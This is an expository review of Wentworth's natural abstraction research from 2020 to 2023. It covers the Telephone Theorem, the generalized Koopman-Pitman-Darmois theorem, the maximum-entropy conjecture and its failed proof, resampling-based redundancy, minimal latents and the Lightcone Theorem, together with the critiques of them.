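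The limit itself causes a more serious difficulty. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases it long before it reaches another galaxy. Taken literally, an infinite sequence of layers would therefore exclude rotation speed from the abstractions, along with chairs, trees and almost everything else people have words for. A reader of the 2021 post made a similar point about walking away from a picture. Details disappear gradually, at every scale, so it would make more sense to ask how far each piece of information travels than whether it travels for ever.

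The limit leaves out information that lasts for a long time but not forever. Suppose a message has two bits, and at each step the first has a 10 percent chance of flipping and the second a one in ten million chance. By step 100 the first bit is useless, but the second is almost perfect and remains so until step 10,000 and beyond, so the line carries almost exactly one bit during that time. After 100 million steps the second bit is gone too, and f∞ gives even odds for both. Yet anyone working at a realistic distance would call the second bit the abstraction. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggested studying such plateaus, where the information stays level for a while before it falls again.

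Lang also raised a problem with the direction of the summary. In the 2020 definition, one summarises a nearby object to predict distant things, whereas in the theorem one summarises the distant layer Xₜ, through P(X₀|Xₜ), to predict the original message X₀. In the string example, an observer at layer 20 would average about a million lengths. The theorem does not justify rounding off the length of the first string, since even a tiny change in that length slightly shifts the prediction about every later layer. Wentworth had written that people's abstractions are summaries of information relevant at a distance and that his theorems showed what form those summaries take. Lang could not see how the mathematics justified discarding information about nearby things.

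### Charges of tautology and overselling

In the same comment on *The Telephone Theorem*, Lang gave a summary he called uncharitable: to predict M₀ from Mₙ, it is enough to keep P(M₀|Mₙ), and these distributions grow closer together along the chain. He considered the first half tautological and thought the second half amounts to saying that one cannot keep losing information forever. He added that tautologies can have interesting structure and that he had not found the proof trivial.

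He was right about the first half, which holds for any two variables and which Wentworth had already proved in 2020. Convergence is a real but modest result, and its generality limits its use here. The proof's only assumption about physics is that influences pass through the layers in order, so the theorem would hold in a world where every detail survived for ever and in one where nothing survived a single step. Abstractability is the claim that our world lies between these extremes, closer to the second, so the theorem can't be evidence for it. That evidence has to come from physics, or from simulations of the kind Wentworth had proposed in April 2021. A year later, one reviewer recommended the post largely because it pointed towards a broader direction of research.

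Nate Soares, who had earlier pursued similar ideas at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a harsher assessment on 28 March 2023. He shared the hope that human concepts might resemble the energy of a gas, which even a vastly better predictor would have to use if it could not simulate the gas perfectly. He had questioned Wentworth at length, in person and online, and thought well of his intuitions, but he found the technical results oversold. As an example, he cited a sentence in which Wentworth said what "the theorems in this post show" about the summaries people use. Soares took this as a promise that Wentworth could trace the English claim back to the mathematics, but he looked for the connection and could not find it. He thought the results were suggestive only to someone who already shared Wentworth's intuitions.

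Soares also objected that the theorem applies only to infinite chains, and that its conclusion there is not the limit of anything sensible about finite ones. This is too strong for the theorem as Chan, Lang and Jenner proved it. The equation between lost bits and average disagreement holds for any two layers, however short the chain. The theorem also implies that if the original message has 1,000 bits of entropy, fewer than 10,000 steps can each lose more than a tenth of a bit, so in a chain of a million steps at least 99 percent lose no more than that. But the finite version can't identify information that will last, because small losses add up, as they do for the flipped bit, so Soares's objection still applies to Wentworth's intended use of the theorem.

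In reply to the critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner, Wentworth conceded the main point and wrote that he had been "a bit overexcited" when he called the claim basically proven. For a while he had assumed that deterministic constraints would be low-dimensional in practice, an intuition from physics, where a few conserved quantities often suffice. In hindsight, he said, he at least could not demonstrate this to others, and it was arguably false in general. He also told Soares that they had talked when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak, and that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite systems.

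He defended his informal style, however, saying that he preferred to sketch proofs until he knew which formalism was right, because a rigorous proof about the wrong objects would be wasted effort. That is a fair reason to postpone rigour, but not to call a claim proven when he had only sketched a proof. One of the critique's three authors replied that most of his writing suggested that much of the theory was already finished.

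### True but no longer the foundation

None of the critics found an error in the theorem. It lost its central place because it could not define an abstraction until someone chose a sequence of Markov blankets, and different choices give different summaries of the same object. For the book in the drawer, the text survives if the layers are successive years, but hardly any of it gets out if they are shells of space around the drawer at about the same time. The theorem holds for both sequences and gives no reason to prefer either. The 2020 definition had the same problem, since its answer depended on where one drew the edge of the neighbourhood.

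If each layer alone is enough to compute a quantity, as in the theorem's conclusion, then the system contains many copies of that quantity. Wentworth noticed that this redundancy was the property that mattered, and by February 2022 he had begun to define abstractions by it, without having to fix a direction of increasing distance.

The 2021 post also left open what Wentworth described as the biggest remaining question about how to represent abstractions. A constraint identifies the quantity that survives, such as the energy of the gas, but reasoning about a distant part of the system also requires a distribution over its states given that quantity. In practice these distributions seemed to belong to exponential families, but he did not yet have a satisfying explanation of when or why.

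## Exponential families and the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, 2021 to 2023

Wentworth wrote about exponential families in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, posted on 15 July 2021, about six weeks before the Telephone Theorem. The post extends a theorem from the 1930s about when a large body of data has a short summary. If the extension applied to abstractions, a chair could be described by a list of features with a weight for each, instead of a table of 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

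### The theorem of the 1930s

Someone estimating the mean and variance of a normal distribution from a million readings needs only the number of readings, their sum, and the sum of their squares. These three numbers are a sufficient statistic, and its size stays the same however many readings there are. Koopman, Pitman and Darmois independently worked out which distributions allow this.

Their theorem concerns independent readings from one distribution with an unknown parameter θ, where the range of possible readings is the same for every θ. A sufficient statistic whose size stays fixed as the data grow exists if and only if the distribution has the form

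P(x|θ) = (1/Z(θ)) · exp( u(θ) · g(x) ) · h(x)

Here u(θ) and g(x) are lists of the same fixed length, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Z(θ) makes the probabilities add to one. A family of distributions of this form is called an exponential family. Because θ and x appear together only in the exponent, n readings affect the estimate of θ only through the total g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ). For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², g(x) is (x, x²) and u is (μ/σ², −1/(2σ²)).

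To see why most distributions fail, suppose the spread is known and only the center θ is unknown. Each normal reading adds to the log-likelihood a parabola in θ that peaks at the reading. The sum of a million such parabolas is another parabola, which can be described by two numbers, its peak and its width. The Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped, but its tails thin out so slowly that extreme readings are common. Each Cauchy reading x adds the curve −ln(1 + (x − θ)²), and the shape of the sum depends on where every reading fell, so no exact summary is shorter than the list of readings.

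The theorem also needs the condition on the range. Suppose buses run exactly every θ minutes, so a passenger who arrives at a random time waits anywhere from 0 to θ minutes with equal probability. After n waits, the probability density of the data is 1/θⁿ if θ is at least as long as the longest wait, and zero otherwise. The longest wait is therefore sufficient for any n, although these uniform distributions do not form an exponential family. The theorem doesn't apply to them because the range of possible waits depends on θ. Wentworth's post omitted the condition, and he accepted a reader's correction. His proof needs it because he takes logarithms of probabilities, which fails when a probability is zero.

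Cook's *Sufficient statistic paradox* describes a paradox that the statistician Persi Diaconis found in the theorem in 1988. Statistics is useful only if it can reduce large amounts of data to a few numbers, but under the theorem this seems possible only if nature follows very special laws that nobody believes in. To resolve this, Diaconis suggested that the summary could grow with the data, or that it could keep nearly all the information instead of all of it. Wentworth instead expected most of the variables in complicated systems to have the exponential form, because small summaries of those systems do seem to exist.

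### Variables that depend on one another

The classical theorem assumes independent samples from a single distribution, but the atoms in a gear interact. Wentworth generalized the theorem to variables that need not be independent or identically distributed, provided that their direct interactions are sparse.

He works with a causal network, in which each variable Xᵢ depends directly on a few others, its parents, written paᵢ. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be continuous variables whose joint distribution, given Θ, is the product of the factors P(Xᵢ | paᵢ, Θ). Suppose that D numbers computed from X keep everything X reveals about Θ. Then

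P(X|Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp( u(Θ) · Σ_{i∉E} gᵢ ) · Π_{i∉E} P(Xᵢ | paᵢ, θ₀) · Π_{i∈E} P(Xᵢ | paᵢ, Θ)

Each gᵢ is a list of at most D numbers computed from Xᵢ and its parents, and θ₀ is an arbitrary fixed value of Θ. For variables outside E, Θ acts only through the exponent, as in an exponential family, while variables in E can depend on Θ in any way.

An example with independent variables shows why there have to be exceptions. A thousand thermometers measure the temperature of a bath with normal errors of known size, and one faulty instrument measures it with Cauchy errors. Two numbers, the faulty reading and the sum of the thousand good ones, are a sufficient statistic for the temperature. An exception is a variable that the summary can store in full, and a summary of D numbers has room for at most D of them.

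In a network, exceptions come in clusters. If X₅ in a Markov chain is a stored variable, the theorem does not constrain the factors for X₄, X₅, X₆ and X₇, because each involves X₅ or one of its neighbours. In general, the exceptions include up to D variables, their Markov blankets and the children of everything in those blankets. Wentworth puts the total below k²D if each blanket has at most k variables. For a network wired like a circuit of logic gates, each with two inputs and feeding two others, k is 6. If ten numbers summarize a million such variables, there are therefore fewer than 360 exceptions.

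The number of exceptions depends on how sparse the network is. If one variable directly influences all the others, a single stored variable next to it can make every variable an exception, and the theorem then holds trivially. Wentworth considered this a mild restriction, since physical influences are mostly local.

The theorem also holds in only one direction. If a summary of D numbers exists, the distribution must have the form above, but a distribution of that form is guaranteed only a longer summary, which contains the D totals and the value of every exceptional variable. When the variables are independent, it has at most 2D numbers. Wentworth claims in a companion post, *The Additive Summary Equation*, that the gap between D and 2D can be closed for independent variables, but he leaves the proof as an exercise and advises readers not to attempt it.

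If the variables are independent and identically distributed, there are no exceptions. Swapping an exceptional variable with an ordinary one leaves the distribution unchanged, so both must have the ordinary form. This recovers the theorem of the 1930s with a small improvement, because the new result holds for any finite number of variables greater than D and does not require an unlimited number.

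A reader asked about summaries that grow with the data, the first of Diaconis's ways around the theorem. Wentworth replied that the theorem still applies whenever the summary is smaller than the data. He imagined someone measuring a car's wheels, axle, gears and cylinders one after another. Occasionally a measurement adds a new kind of information and the summary gains an entry, but this happens less and less often. The reply is correct, but each new entry also adds a term to the exponent, so the exponential form becomes less restrictive as the summary grows.

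### The additive summary equation

The proof turns a question about probabilities into one about sums. For every possible value θ, take the logarithm of P(X|θ)/P(X|θ₀), and collect the results in one long list L(X) with an entry for each θ. By Bayes' rule, this list is the same as the log-odds on θ after seeing the data minus the log-odds before, so one can compute it from any sufficient statistic G(X). The logarithm also turns the product of factors into a sum. Together, these facts give the additive summary equation:

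F(G(X)) = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

where F is some function and each Lᵢ depends only on Xᵢ and its parents.

The list depends on X only through the D numbers in G, so at any given X, small changes to the variables can move it in at most D independent directions. We choose a point X⁰ where the number of independent directions is largest, and a set B of at most D variables whose small changes span all of them.

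The directions in which B's variables can change the list depend only on B and its neighbours, meaning the variables that share a term with something in B. If B and its neighbours stay fixed, these directions stay the same however much the other variables change. Distant variables cannot add a new direction, because the number of directions would then exceed the maximum, so they can change the list only along the same few fixed directions.

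Adding up these changes on the way from X⁰ to X gives

L(X) = (terms that involve B's neighbourhood) + U · Σ gᵢ(X) + C

where the fixed matrix U holds the directions and C is a constant list. The matrix has a row for each value of θ, and those rows are the u(Θ) in the theorem. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the exponential form. The terms that involve B's neighbourhood are the exceptions. Once the neighbourhood moves, B's directions can change, and the argument no longer constrains those terms.

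The proof assumes that all the functions are differentiable. Another reader noticed that without this assumption, a limit of "D numbers" would not restrict anything. Two numbers can be packed into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.123 and 0.456 become 0.142536. The same trick packs a million readings into a single number. Such a code is useless as a summary, and it is not smooth, because tiny changes in the packed number can produce large changes in the numbers it encodes.

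### The maximum-entropy conjecture

The theorem takes the parameter Θ and the small summary as given. Wentworth wanted a result that started from an abstraction and gave the distribution of the low-level details. Physicists do this by choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with the known averages. If all one knows about a die is that its average roll is 4.5, this method gives face k a probability proportional to exp(0.37k), so a one comes up 5 percent of the time and a six 35 percent. The 0.37 is a Lagrange multiplier, set so that the average is 4.5. For a gas of known average energy, the same method gives the Boltzmann distribution, in which a state's probability falls exponentially as its energy rises.

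On 18 May 2022, in *Maxent and Abstractions*, Wentworth conjectured that natural abstractions in general work this way. If A stands for the high-level variables and X for the low-level ones, the conjecture is that

P(X|A) = (1/Z) · P(X) · exp( λ(A) · Σ gᵢ(Xᵢ, paᵢ) )

The features are sums of local terms, as a gas's energy is a sum over its molecules, and the abstraction amounts to the list of multipliers λ. An algorithm looking for abstractions would then only need to find the features and their weights. Wentworth gave two arguments for the conjecture and listed the weaknesses of each.

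The argument from the Telephone Theorem starts with how predictions change along a chain of Markov blankets. The prediction of X from one layer is a weighted mixture of the predictions from the layer before:

P(X|Mₙ₊₁) = Σ P(X|Mₙ) · P(Mₙ|Mₙ₊₁)

The entropy of a mixture is never lower than the average entropy of its parts, so on average the predictions grow less certain with distance, while some expected values stay the same. Wentworth expected the entropy to rise until only those expected values limited it, giving the predictions the maximum-entropy form. He called the argument hand-wavy, though he had checked the result by computer on small systems. He also pointed out that the argument treats distance as a single line, so it cannot be used to show that the features are sums of local terms.

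Another weakness, which the Telephone Theorem shares, is that the argument does not limit how many expected values survive. Suppose the faulty instrument measures a length once, with Cauchy errors, and everyone down the line copies its reading perfectly. Only that one number gets through. But the distribution of the length given the reading does not have the exponential form with any finite list of features, for the same reason that Cauchy data have no short summary. Every expected value survives in this chain from the first layer on, so the maximum-entropy form holds only if one allows infinitely many features.

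Wentworth's other argument applied the generalized theorem to his newer definition of abstraction, in which one repeatedly discards a variable, redraws it given the others, and keeps whatever information survives. Call the starting state X⁰ and the state after many redraws X. Wentworth substituted X⁰ for Θ and the surviving quantities F(X) for the summary. If F is much smaller than X, and if P(X|X⁰) factors along the same network as the original system, the theorem gives the conjectured form, apart from the exceptions.

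The exceptions troubled Wentworth less than the difference between redrawing variables and moving far away. Both destroy information, and they leave the same information in the ideal limit, but he did not know whether they still agree under realistic approximations. He had no efficient way to compute both in a large system and check. The requirement that F be small is also an assumption.

### The proof that failed

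At the end of 2022, in *The Plan* (2022), an annual update on his research, Wentworth announced that he had found "a satisfying proof" of the maximum-entropy form for abstractions in causal networks. He said he had a new idea for using it every week or two. He planned to write a paper, and his next practical step was to build algorithms based on the form, because his and Jeffery Andrade's attempts to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, had mostly failed. He also wrote that his theory was moving faster than expected and his practical work more slowly, which he called a possible warning sign, though not yet a worrying one.

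By mid-March 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner had reported that the proof was wrong and that Wentworth, whom they had talked to while writing their critique, now gave an 80 percent chance that the whole statement was false. The error was in the factorization theorem, which claims that P(X|X⁰) factors along the original network. Wentworth had stated this claim without a proof in May 2022.

A small example shows how the claim can fail. Two people each throw a die. A third writes "high" on a card if the total is eight or more and "low" otherwise, and a fourth copies the card. Suppose we then repeatedly redraw the two dice, the card and the copy, one at a time, each given the other three. The card and the copy cannot change, because each must match the other. The dice do change, but only to totals that match the card. After many redraws, the word on the card is the only information left about the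 original throws.

In the original network, neither die influences the other, so if the claim were true, the dice would still be independent given the starting state. But if the card says "high", a two on one die forces a six on the other, which turns up only a third of the time when the first die is unknown. The dice become dependent because the surviving information is about their total. The maximum-entropy form happens to hold in this example, since restricting the original distribution to "high" cards gives the right one. So the failure of the factorization removes the argument for the conjecture but does not disprove it.

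Wentworth's 80 percent is a judgement, not a counterexample, so one could still hope for a weaker version of the conjecture that allows more exceptions or covers only a special class of networks. But of his 2022 arguments, only the hand-wavy one from the Telephone Theorem remains.

### What is left of the theorem

The generalized theorem does not depend on the conjecture, and it still stands. Lang wrote a formal proof for the 2023 critique, though he and his co-authors noted that some regularity conditions still needed clarifying. His version requires only that the distribution be a product of positive factors that each involve a few variables, so it also covers Markov random fields, which are networks whose connections have no direction.

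In an appendix to the critique, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner call the theorem's relevance to abstraction unclear, based on their conversations with Wentworth, and suggest that readers may want to "deprioritize" it. Its conclusion has force only where a small summary exists, so it cannot help show that the world has small summaries. Applying it to an abstraction would also require treating the distant variables as Θ and checking that the nearby variables still form a sparse network once the distant ones are known. This works if the distant variables are causes of everything else, as a parameter is in an estimation problem. If they are effects, conditioning on them can make independent variables dependent, as the card does with the dice.

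Real summaries are also approximate, which was Diaconis's second way out of the paradox. Wentworth expected the theorem to survive approximation, because the proof's steps are smooth and small violations of the assumptions should lead to small violations of the conclusion. He did not prove this, and it is doubtful when the violations are measured in bits. For n Cauchy readings with an unknown centre θ, the median is a single number, yet for large n it carries only about 0.15 bits less information about θ than all the readings together, while the total information keeps growing with n. The most likely value of θ given the readings loses even less, and its loss shrinks towards zero as n grows. So a one-number summary can be almost perfect even though none of the readings has a distribution close to the exponential form. An approximate version of the theorem would need a stricter standard than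 lost bits, for instance one that also limits how the summary responds to each small change in the data.

*KPD is a weak obstruction*, a later post, argues that the classical theorem's assumption of independence is needlessly strong if the goal is only to compress data. It is enough that the order of the data doesn't affect the conclusion one wants to draw. Any function that ignores order can be built from sums of powers of the data, such as the sum and the sum of squares, and an agent can save space by keeping only the first few of these sums.

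The argument applies only where order is irrelevant, and order matters for many everyday concepts. The author's example is a photograph of a cat, which becomes unrecognisable when its pixels are shuffled. Keeping only the first few sums is also an extra assumption, with the same role as the small summary in Wentworth's theorem. Wentworth had already replaced independence with sparse networks in 2021, so the criticism applies more strongly to the original theorem than to his.

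The post's more useful point for the maximum-entropy conjecture is that a high-level quantity does not determine the low-level distribution. Suppose a machine turns a rock containing two carbon isotopes into sheets one atom thick. Weighing a sheet and measuring its area gives the overall proportion of each isotope, but many models agree on this proportion and disagree about how often all the atoms in one cell of the lattice are the same isotope. Maximum entropy picks out one of these models. The post replaces entropy with a wider class of measures, the f-divergences, which pick out others. It argues that some of these fit nature better because they produce power laws, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution.

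The post's claim that exponential families cannot produce power laws is too strong. Pareto distributions, a standard kind of power law, form an exponential family when their minimum is fixed, with the logarithm of x as the feature. The claim holds for the usual constraints, such as a fixed mean and variance.

A commenter raised a more practical difficulty. One can often guess where variables are nearly independent and have a small summary, so that the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem ought to apply. If it then fails, the surprise is worth investigating. The commenter saw no comparable sign of where the wider class of models ought to apply. The author replied that power laws are common and that many systems have symmetries weaker than independence. These are reasons to want other models, but they don't determine which f-divergence to use for a given system.

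## From distance to redundancy, 2022 to 2023

The Telephone Theorem of 2021 describes what information persists through an infinite sequence of Markov blankets, but someone has to choose the sequence. In the AXRP interview of May 2022, Filan gave the example of a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting The Simpsons and the other the heart rate of everyone inside. If the blankets follow the first beam outwards, the abstraction of the house is the cartoon. If they follow the second, it is the heart rates, and in most other directions it is neither. Wentworth agreed that the answer depends on the direction, but said he also had versions of the theory without blankets, in which one looks for regions whose parts share a lot of information. The cone of air in front of the first antenna is such a region, because any part of it carries the episode, just as any part of a gear carries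 the rotation speed.

Wentworth had published a version of this kind three months earlier, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. It starts from the idea that one can learn a good concept in many places and apply it in many others. Someone can learn from almost any pencil that pencils are usually wood around a graphite core, and can then predict what almost any other pencil is made of. He came to this intuition only after he had found a way to define redundancy mathematically.

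### Redrawing one variable at a time

Suppose a geneticist has the genomes of a thousand random people and loses one. At most positions the other 999 agree, so the lost genome almost certainly matched them. At the few positions where they differ, if 10 percent carry a certain mutation, the lost genome had roughly a 10 percent chance of carrying it. Wentworth turned this kind of guess into a procedure that discards one variable, draws a new value for it from its distribution given all the others, and repeats this with randomly picked variables for a very long time. If each genome is a variable, the quirks of individual genomes soon disappear, but whatever they all have in common stays, because each new genome is drawn based on the other 999.

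Write X⁰ = (X₁, …, Xₙ) for the starting state. Each step picks a number i and replaces Xᵢ with a draw from P(Xᵢ | X₋ᵢ), where X₋ᵢ stands for all the variables except Xᵢ. If X^∞ is the state after arbitrarily many steps, the redundant information in the system is whatever the start and the end still share:

I(X⁰; X^∞)

The summary F(X⁰) that carries this information can be the distribution P(X^∞ | X⁰). The 2020 version of the theory defined its summary in the same way, but with distant variables in place of the end state X^∞.

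Statisticians call the procedure Gibbs sampling and use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the samples to become independent of the starting point as fast as possible, but Wentworth was interested in the information about the starting point that persists.

His simplest example is a coin and a slip of paper recording how the coin landed. If the record is always right, redrawing either one given the other always gives the same face, so the original result lasts forever. If the record is wrong one time in ten, every redraw has a 10 percent chance of producing a mismatch. After ten redraws the latest value agrees with the original record only 55 percent of the time, and after a hundred the original result is effectively gone. So information lasts indefinitely in such a pair only if an exact constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), carries it.

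### Systems that lose everything

Most real measurements are imperfect records. A reader pointed out that if finitely many variables are normally distributed and imperfectly correlated, the mutual information between their starting and final values falls toward zero as the redraws continue. For example, two such variables with a correlation of 0.99 each carry 2.8 bits about the other, enough to predict it closely. But each redraw multiplies the correlation with the starting value by 0.99. After 100 redraws the correlation is 0.37, which leaves a tenth of a bit, and after 500 almost nothing remains. By the definition, then, the two variables contain no redundant information.

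Finite systems generally end up losing all information about their starting state, so Wentworth worked with infinitely large ones. Physicists model a magnet, for example, as a grid of atoms, each of which tends to point the same way as its neighbours. Below a critical temperature, most of the atoms agree, and redrawing their directions one at a time almost never reverses the majority. In a two-dimensional grid, the typical time before a reversal grows exponentially with the grid's width. Any finite grid still loses its original direction eventually, so I(X⁰; X^∞) is zero, but an infinite grid keeps it, so the mutual information is the one bit that a physicist would expect.

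The trouble is that there are now two limits, and the answer depends on which one comes first. Wentworth's example is a stick of unknown length and N measurements of it, each with an error of standard deviation σ. One redraws the length given the measurements, then the measurements given the length, and repeats this T times. The average measurement wanders by about

σ · √(2T/N)

With a million measurements, each accurate to a millimetre, a hundred rounds move the average by 0.014 millimetres, so the length looks like a conserved quantity. After a million rounds the average has moved by 1.4 millimetres, and it keeps wandering without limit. The length therefore counts as redundant information only if N goes to infinity before T. Wentworth left the order of the limits open, hoping a mathematician would settle it, but none had when Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the work a year later. They also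 noted that nobody had specified in what sense the process converges to X^∞.

In an infinite system, the start and end states may share infinitely many bits, so there may be no small summary. Exact duplicates cause a similar problem even in small systems. If every variable appears twice, each copy restores the other, and the entire system counts as redundant. Chan, Lang and Jenner proposed redrawing several variables at once, so that only information present in many places would survive. In a finite system, however, this requires choosing how many variables to redraw, and they saw no principled way to do so.

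Another reader asked whose probabilities the sampler uses. If the physical world contains no randomness, P(Xᵢ | X₋ᵢ) describes somebody's uncertainty, so two observers with different knowledge might find different things redundant. Wentworth thought of his calculations as using a "God's eye" model of the environment, and hoped to ask later which models an agent inside it could form. This postponed the reader's question, because the hypothesis is about those agents.

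### Long-range information as redundant information

Wentworth wanted to replace distance with redundancy without losing the earlier results, so he argued that any information that travels far is also redundant. The argument below is a sketch that neither he nor his critics have turned into a proof.

Let B₁, B₂, B₃, … be any sequence of nested Markov blankets that don't overlap, and let f∞ be the summary that the Telephone Theorem gives in the limit. Each variable belongs to at most one blanket, so redrawing it leaves every later blanket unchanged. Since f∞ can be computed from the later blankets alone, however far along the sequence they start, its value doesn't change either. So f∞ survives the sampling, and it must be a function of F(X⁰), which contains everything that survives. This is true for any such sequence of blankets, so the single summary F(X⁰) holds the abstractions for every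 direction at once, including the cartoon and the heart rates.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a single redraw to infinitely many. In an infinite system, every blanket eventually changes, and a quantity that depends only on the far end of the sequence could be preserved at each step and still be lost in the limit. The gap looks repairable by redrawing the odd-numbered blankets while the even-numbered ones preserve the value, and then doing the reverse. But a proof would still need a precise definition of X^∞, which was missing.

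In February 2022 Wentworth also made a stronger claim, that distant parts of a system are independent once F(X⁰) is known. In a gear, for example, the rattling of one chunk of metal would be independent of the rattling of another chunk far away, once the overall rotation is accounted for. To prove this, he first claimed that the system keeps its local structure after conditioning on X⁰, so that influences still pass only between neighbours. He then applied the telephone argument to the conditioned system. Any information that still reached distant parts would have to be a conserved quantity, and F(X⁰) already includes those.

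But the first step of his maximum-entropy proof was the factorization claim, so the proof failed when that claim did. One weakness in the sketch is that it relies on the Hammersley-Clifford theorem, a standard result about networks that requires every combination of values to have a positive probability. The sampler conserves exact constraints, which make some combinations impossible. Wentworth's sketch set this problem aside with a remark about taking limits. The failure left the stronger claim without a proof but didn't affect the argument about f∞, which never uses factorization. When Wentworth published both the claim and the argument, he thought that, together with the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, they had made it roughly feasible to compute abstractions from a model, and that the hard part was over.

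### Minimal latents

In December 2022, Wentworth considered how a mind forms a general concept, such as the idea of trees, after seeing many examples. A common model assumes that individual trees are independent given some latent variable Λ, which holds the facts about trees in general. This condition allows far too many candidates for Λ. A list of every fact about every individual tree also makes the trees independent, but it is useless as a concept.

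He therefore looked for the smallest candidate, Λ*. It has to make the parts independent,

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ*) = P(X₁ | Λ*) · … · P(Xₙ | Λ*)

and for any other latent Λ that also does so,

Λ* → Λ → X

which means that Λ contains everything that Λ* contains about the data. The attraction is easy to see. If two people model the same trees with different latents, and each of those latents makes the trees independent, then both of them already possess Λ*, and the word "tree" has something to refer to that they share.

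The argument that Λ* is redundant is short. With only two trees, X₁ itself is a legitimate latent, because once X₁ is known it has no uncertainty left that could depend on X₂. The same goes for X₂. Everything that Λ* contains about the pair must therefore be present in X₁ alone and also in X₂ alone. With more trees, one takes X₋ᵢ, all the trees but one, as the latent, and gets

Λ* → X₋ᵢ → Xᵢ

for every i. Whatever Λ* contains about the trees, one can recover it with any single tree missing, so redrawing that tree doesn't change it. Λ* can thus depend only on quantities that survive the sampling. Wentworth acknowledged that this was essentially his correspondence theorem of 2020 in a new setting.

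He concluded that Λ* exists exactly when the parts are independent given their perfectly redundant information. Very few systems meet that condition. Two coins that match 90 percent of the time share 0.53 bits, but neither determines anything about the other with certainty. Λ* would therefore have to be empty, and an empty latent can't make the coins independent. Even the die of unknown bias fails for any finite number of rolls. The bias does make the rolls independent, but it isn't minimal, because it can't be determined exactly from all the rolls but one. So the definition excludes the bias, which is the obvious candidate for the abstraction.

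Wentworth responded by weakening the requirement for systems with infinitely many parts. Given Λ, any finite group of parts now only has to be approximately independent of all but finitely many of the others. One can then leave out any finite group of parts when choosing a latent, so Λ* keeps only information that remains after removing any such group. The die example then works, because any infinite set of rolls reveals the bias exactly.

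He also hoped that the exceptions would cover species, since two oaks have more in common than general facts about trees explain. That seems doubtful, because an infinite forest with infinitely many oaks would violate the weakened rule unless Λ also included the facts about oaks.

Wentworth argued that the weakened Λ* always exists in systems where each part interacts with a limited number of neighbours. This argument relied on his February claim about distant parts, so it lost its support when the factorization proof failed. In December 2022, however, he believed that information at a distance, redundant information and minimal latents were equivalent descriptions of abstraction in such systems. He considered this equivalence part of his main mathematical evidence that he was on the right track.

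The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three arguments depend on the same idealisation, in which many parts determine a quantity exactly. Where the parts agree only roughly, as in any finite piece of metal, the exact definitions all give an empty result, so their agreement hardly matters.

Chan, Lang and Jenner suggested testing the idea by training a model on images of handwritten digits, searching for the smallest latent that makes the pixels independent, and checking whether it corresponds to the digit and the style of handwriting. They also suggested redrawing the pixels one at a time to see whether a six remains a six. They warned that the plan had serious flaws. For example, a learned model of the images might contain regularities that real handwriting doesn't.

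### The Lightcone Theorem

Some work in this period addressed finite systems. Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner about a result that requires neither blankets nor sampling. Suppose n variables carry information about a quantity Y, and a procedure removes them one by one, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The losses cannot add up to more than the entropy of Y, so at least one removal loses at most H(Y)/n. If Y takes 20 bits to describe and there are a million variables, then at some step removing even the most informative remaining variable loses at most 0.00002 bits. Removing any other variable at that step would lose no more than this, so whatever the remaining variables reveal about Y is redundant among them. They may reveal nothing, however. If twenty of the variables hold one bit of Y each and the rest are noise, the procedure removes those twenty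 first.

In May 2023, Wentworth proposed a new foundation for the theory in *The Lightcone Theorem*. He objected that the Telephone Theorem and the resampling argument both describe infinite limits. Adding error terms to the old proofs had given weak results. The new theorem is exact and holds after any finite number of steps. Wentworth wrote that a year earlier he would have guessed it could hold only approximately.

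The setting is a network of variables in which each one interacts directly only with its neighbours. The sampler runs for T rounds, and in each round it redraws some variables, no two of which are neighbours. It starts from a state X⁰ drawn from the system's own distribution, so the final state X^T has this distribution too. Pick any regions R₁, …, Rₘ of the network that are all at least 2T links apart. Then

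P(X^T on R₁, …, Rₘ | X⁰) = P(X^T on R₁ | X⁰) · … · P(X^T on Rₘ | X⁰)

Wentworth's proof takes a region R and the variables exactly T links away from it, which form a Markov blanket. It compares the real process with one in which the sampler never redraws the blanket. In that second process, X⁰ determines the blanket's values at every round, so given X⁰, what happens inside the blanket is independent of what happens outside. The difference between the two processes spreads by at most one link per round, so after T rounds it has reached neither R nor any variable 2T or more links from R. R and those distant variables therefore have the same joint distribution in both processes, so R is independent of them given X⁰ in the real process too. Repeating the argument covers any number of regions.

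A reader found a shorter argument. After T rounds, the values in a region depend only on X⁰ and on the random draws made fewer than T links away, and two regions 2T links apart share no such draws.

The theorem makes it possible to regard X⁰ as a latent variable for the system, much like the bias of the die, except that it makes only distant parts independent:

P(X) = Σ P(X | X⁰) · P(X⁰)

In a chain of a million variables with T = 100, any two variables at least 200 links apart are independent given X⁰. This result gives a finite network the independence that was claimed for an infinite one in February 2022, and it doesn't require factorization.

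X⁰ is no use as an abstraction, though, because it is as large as the system. Wentworth next replaced it with Λ = P(X | X⁰), the smallest summary of X⁰ that keeps all its information about X. But Λ still holds every local detail that survives T rounds. A larger T removes more of the detail, while the guarantee then covers only parts that are further apart. Choosing T therefore plays much the same role as choosing where a neighbourhood ends did in 2020. One reader objected that the theorem only lets one discard information that could never have mattered. Wentworth answered that the sampler itself destroys much of the information in X⁰ on the way to X^T. It surely does in most systems, but the theorem doesn't measure how much, and in a chain of perfect copies the sampler destroys nothing.

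He listed two open problems, how to shrink Λ by allowing small errors and how to represent it efficiently. For the first, he considered splitting the sampler's transition probabilities into fast-fading and slow-fading components and keeping the slow ones. This works poorly with measures in bits, because logarithms diverge as probabilities approach zero. Splitting the logarithms of the probabilities instead means the results no longer combine neatly from one round to the next.

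For the second problem, Wentworth imagined large regions with gaps of 2T links between them. The log-probability of these regions given Λ is a sum with one term per region. If the regions cover most of the variables, the sum may approximately describe the whole system, and the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem might then restrict its form. He called the first of these steps "extremely sketchy".

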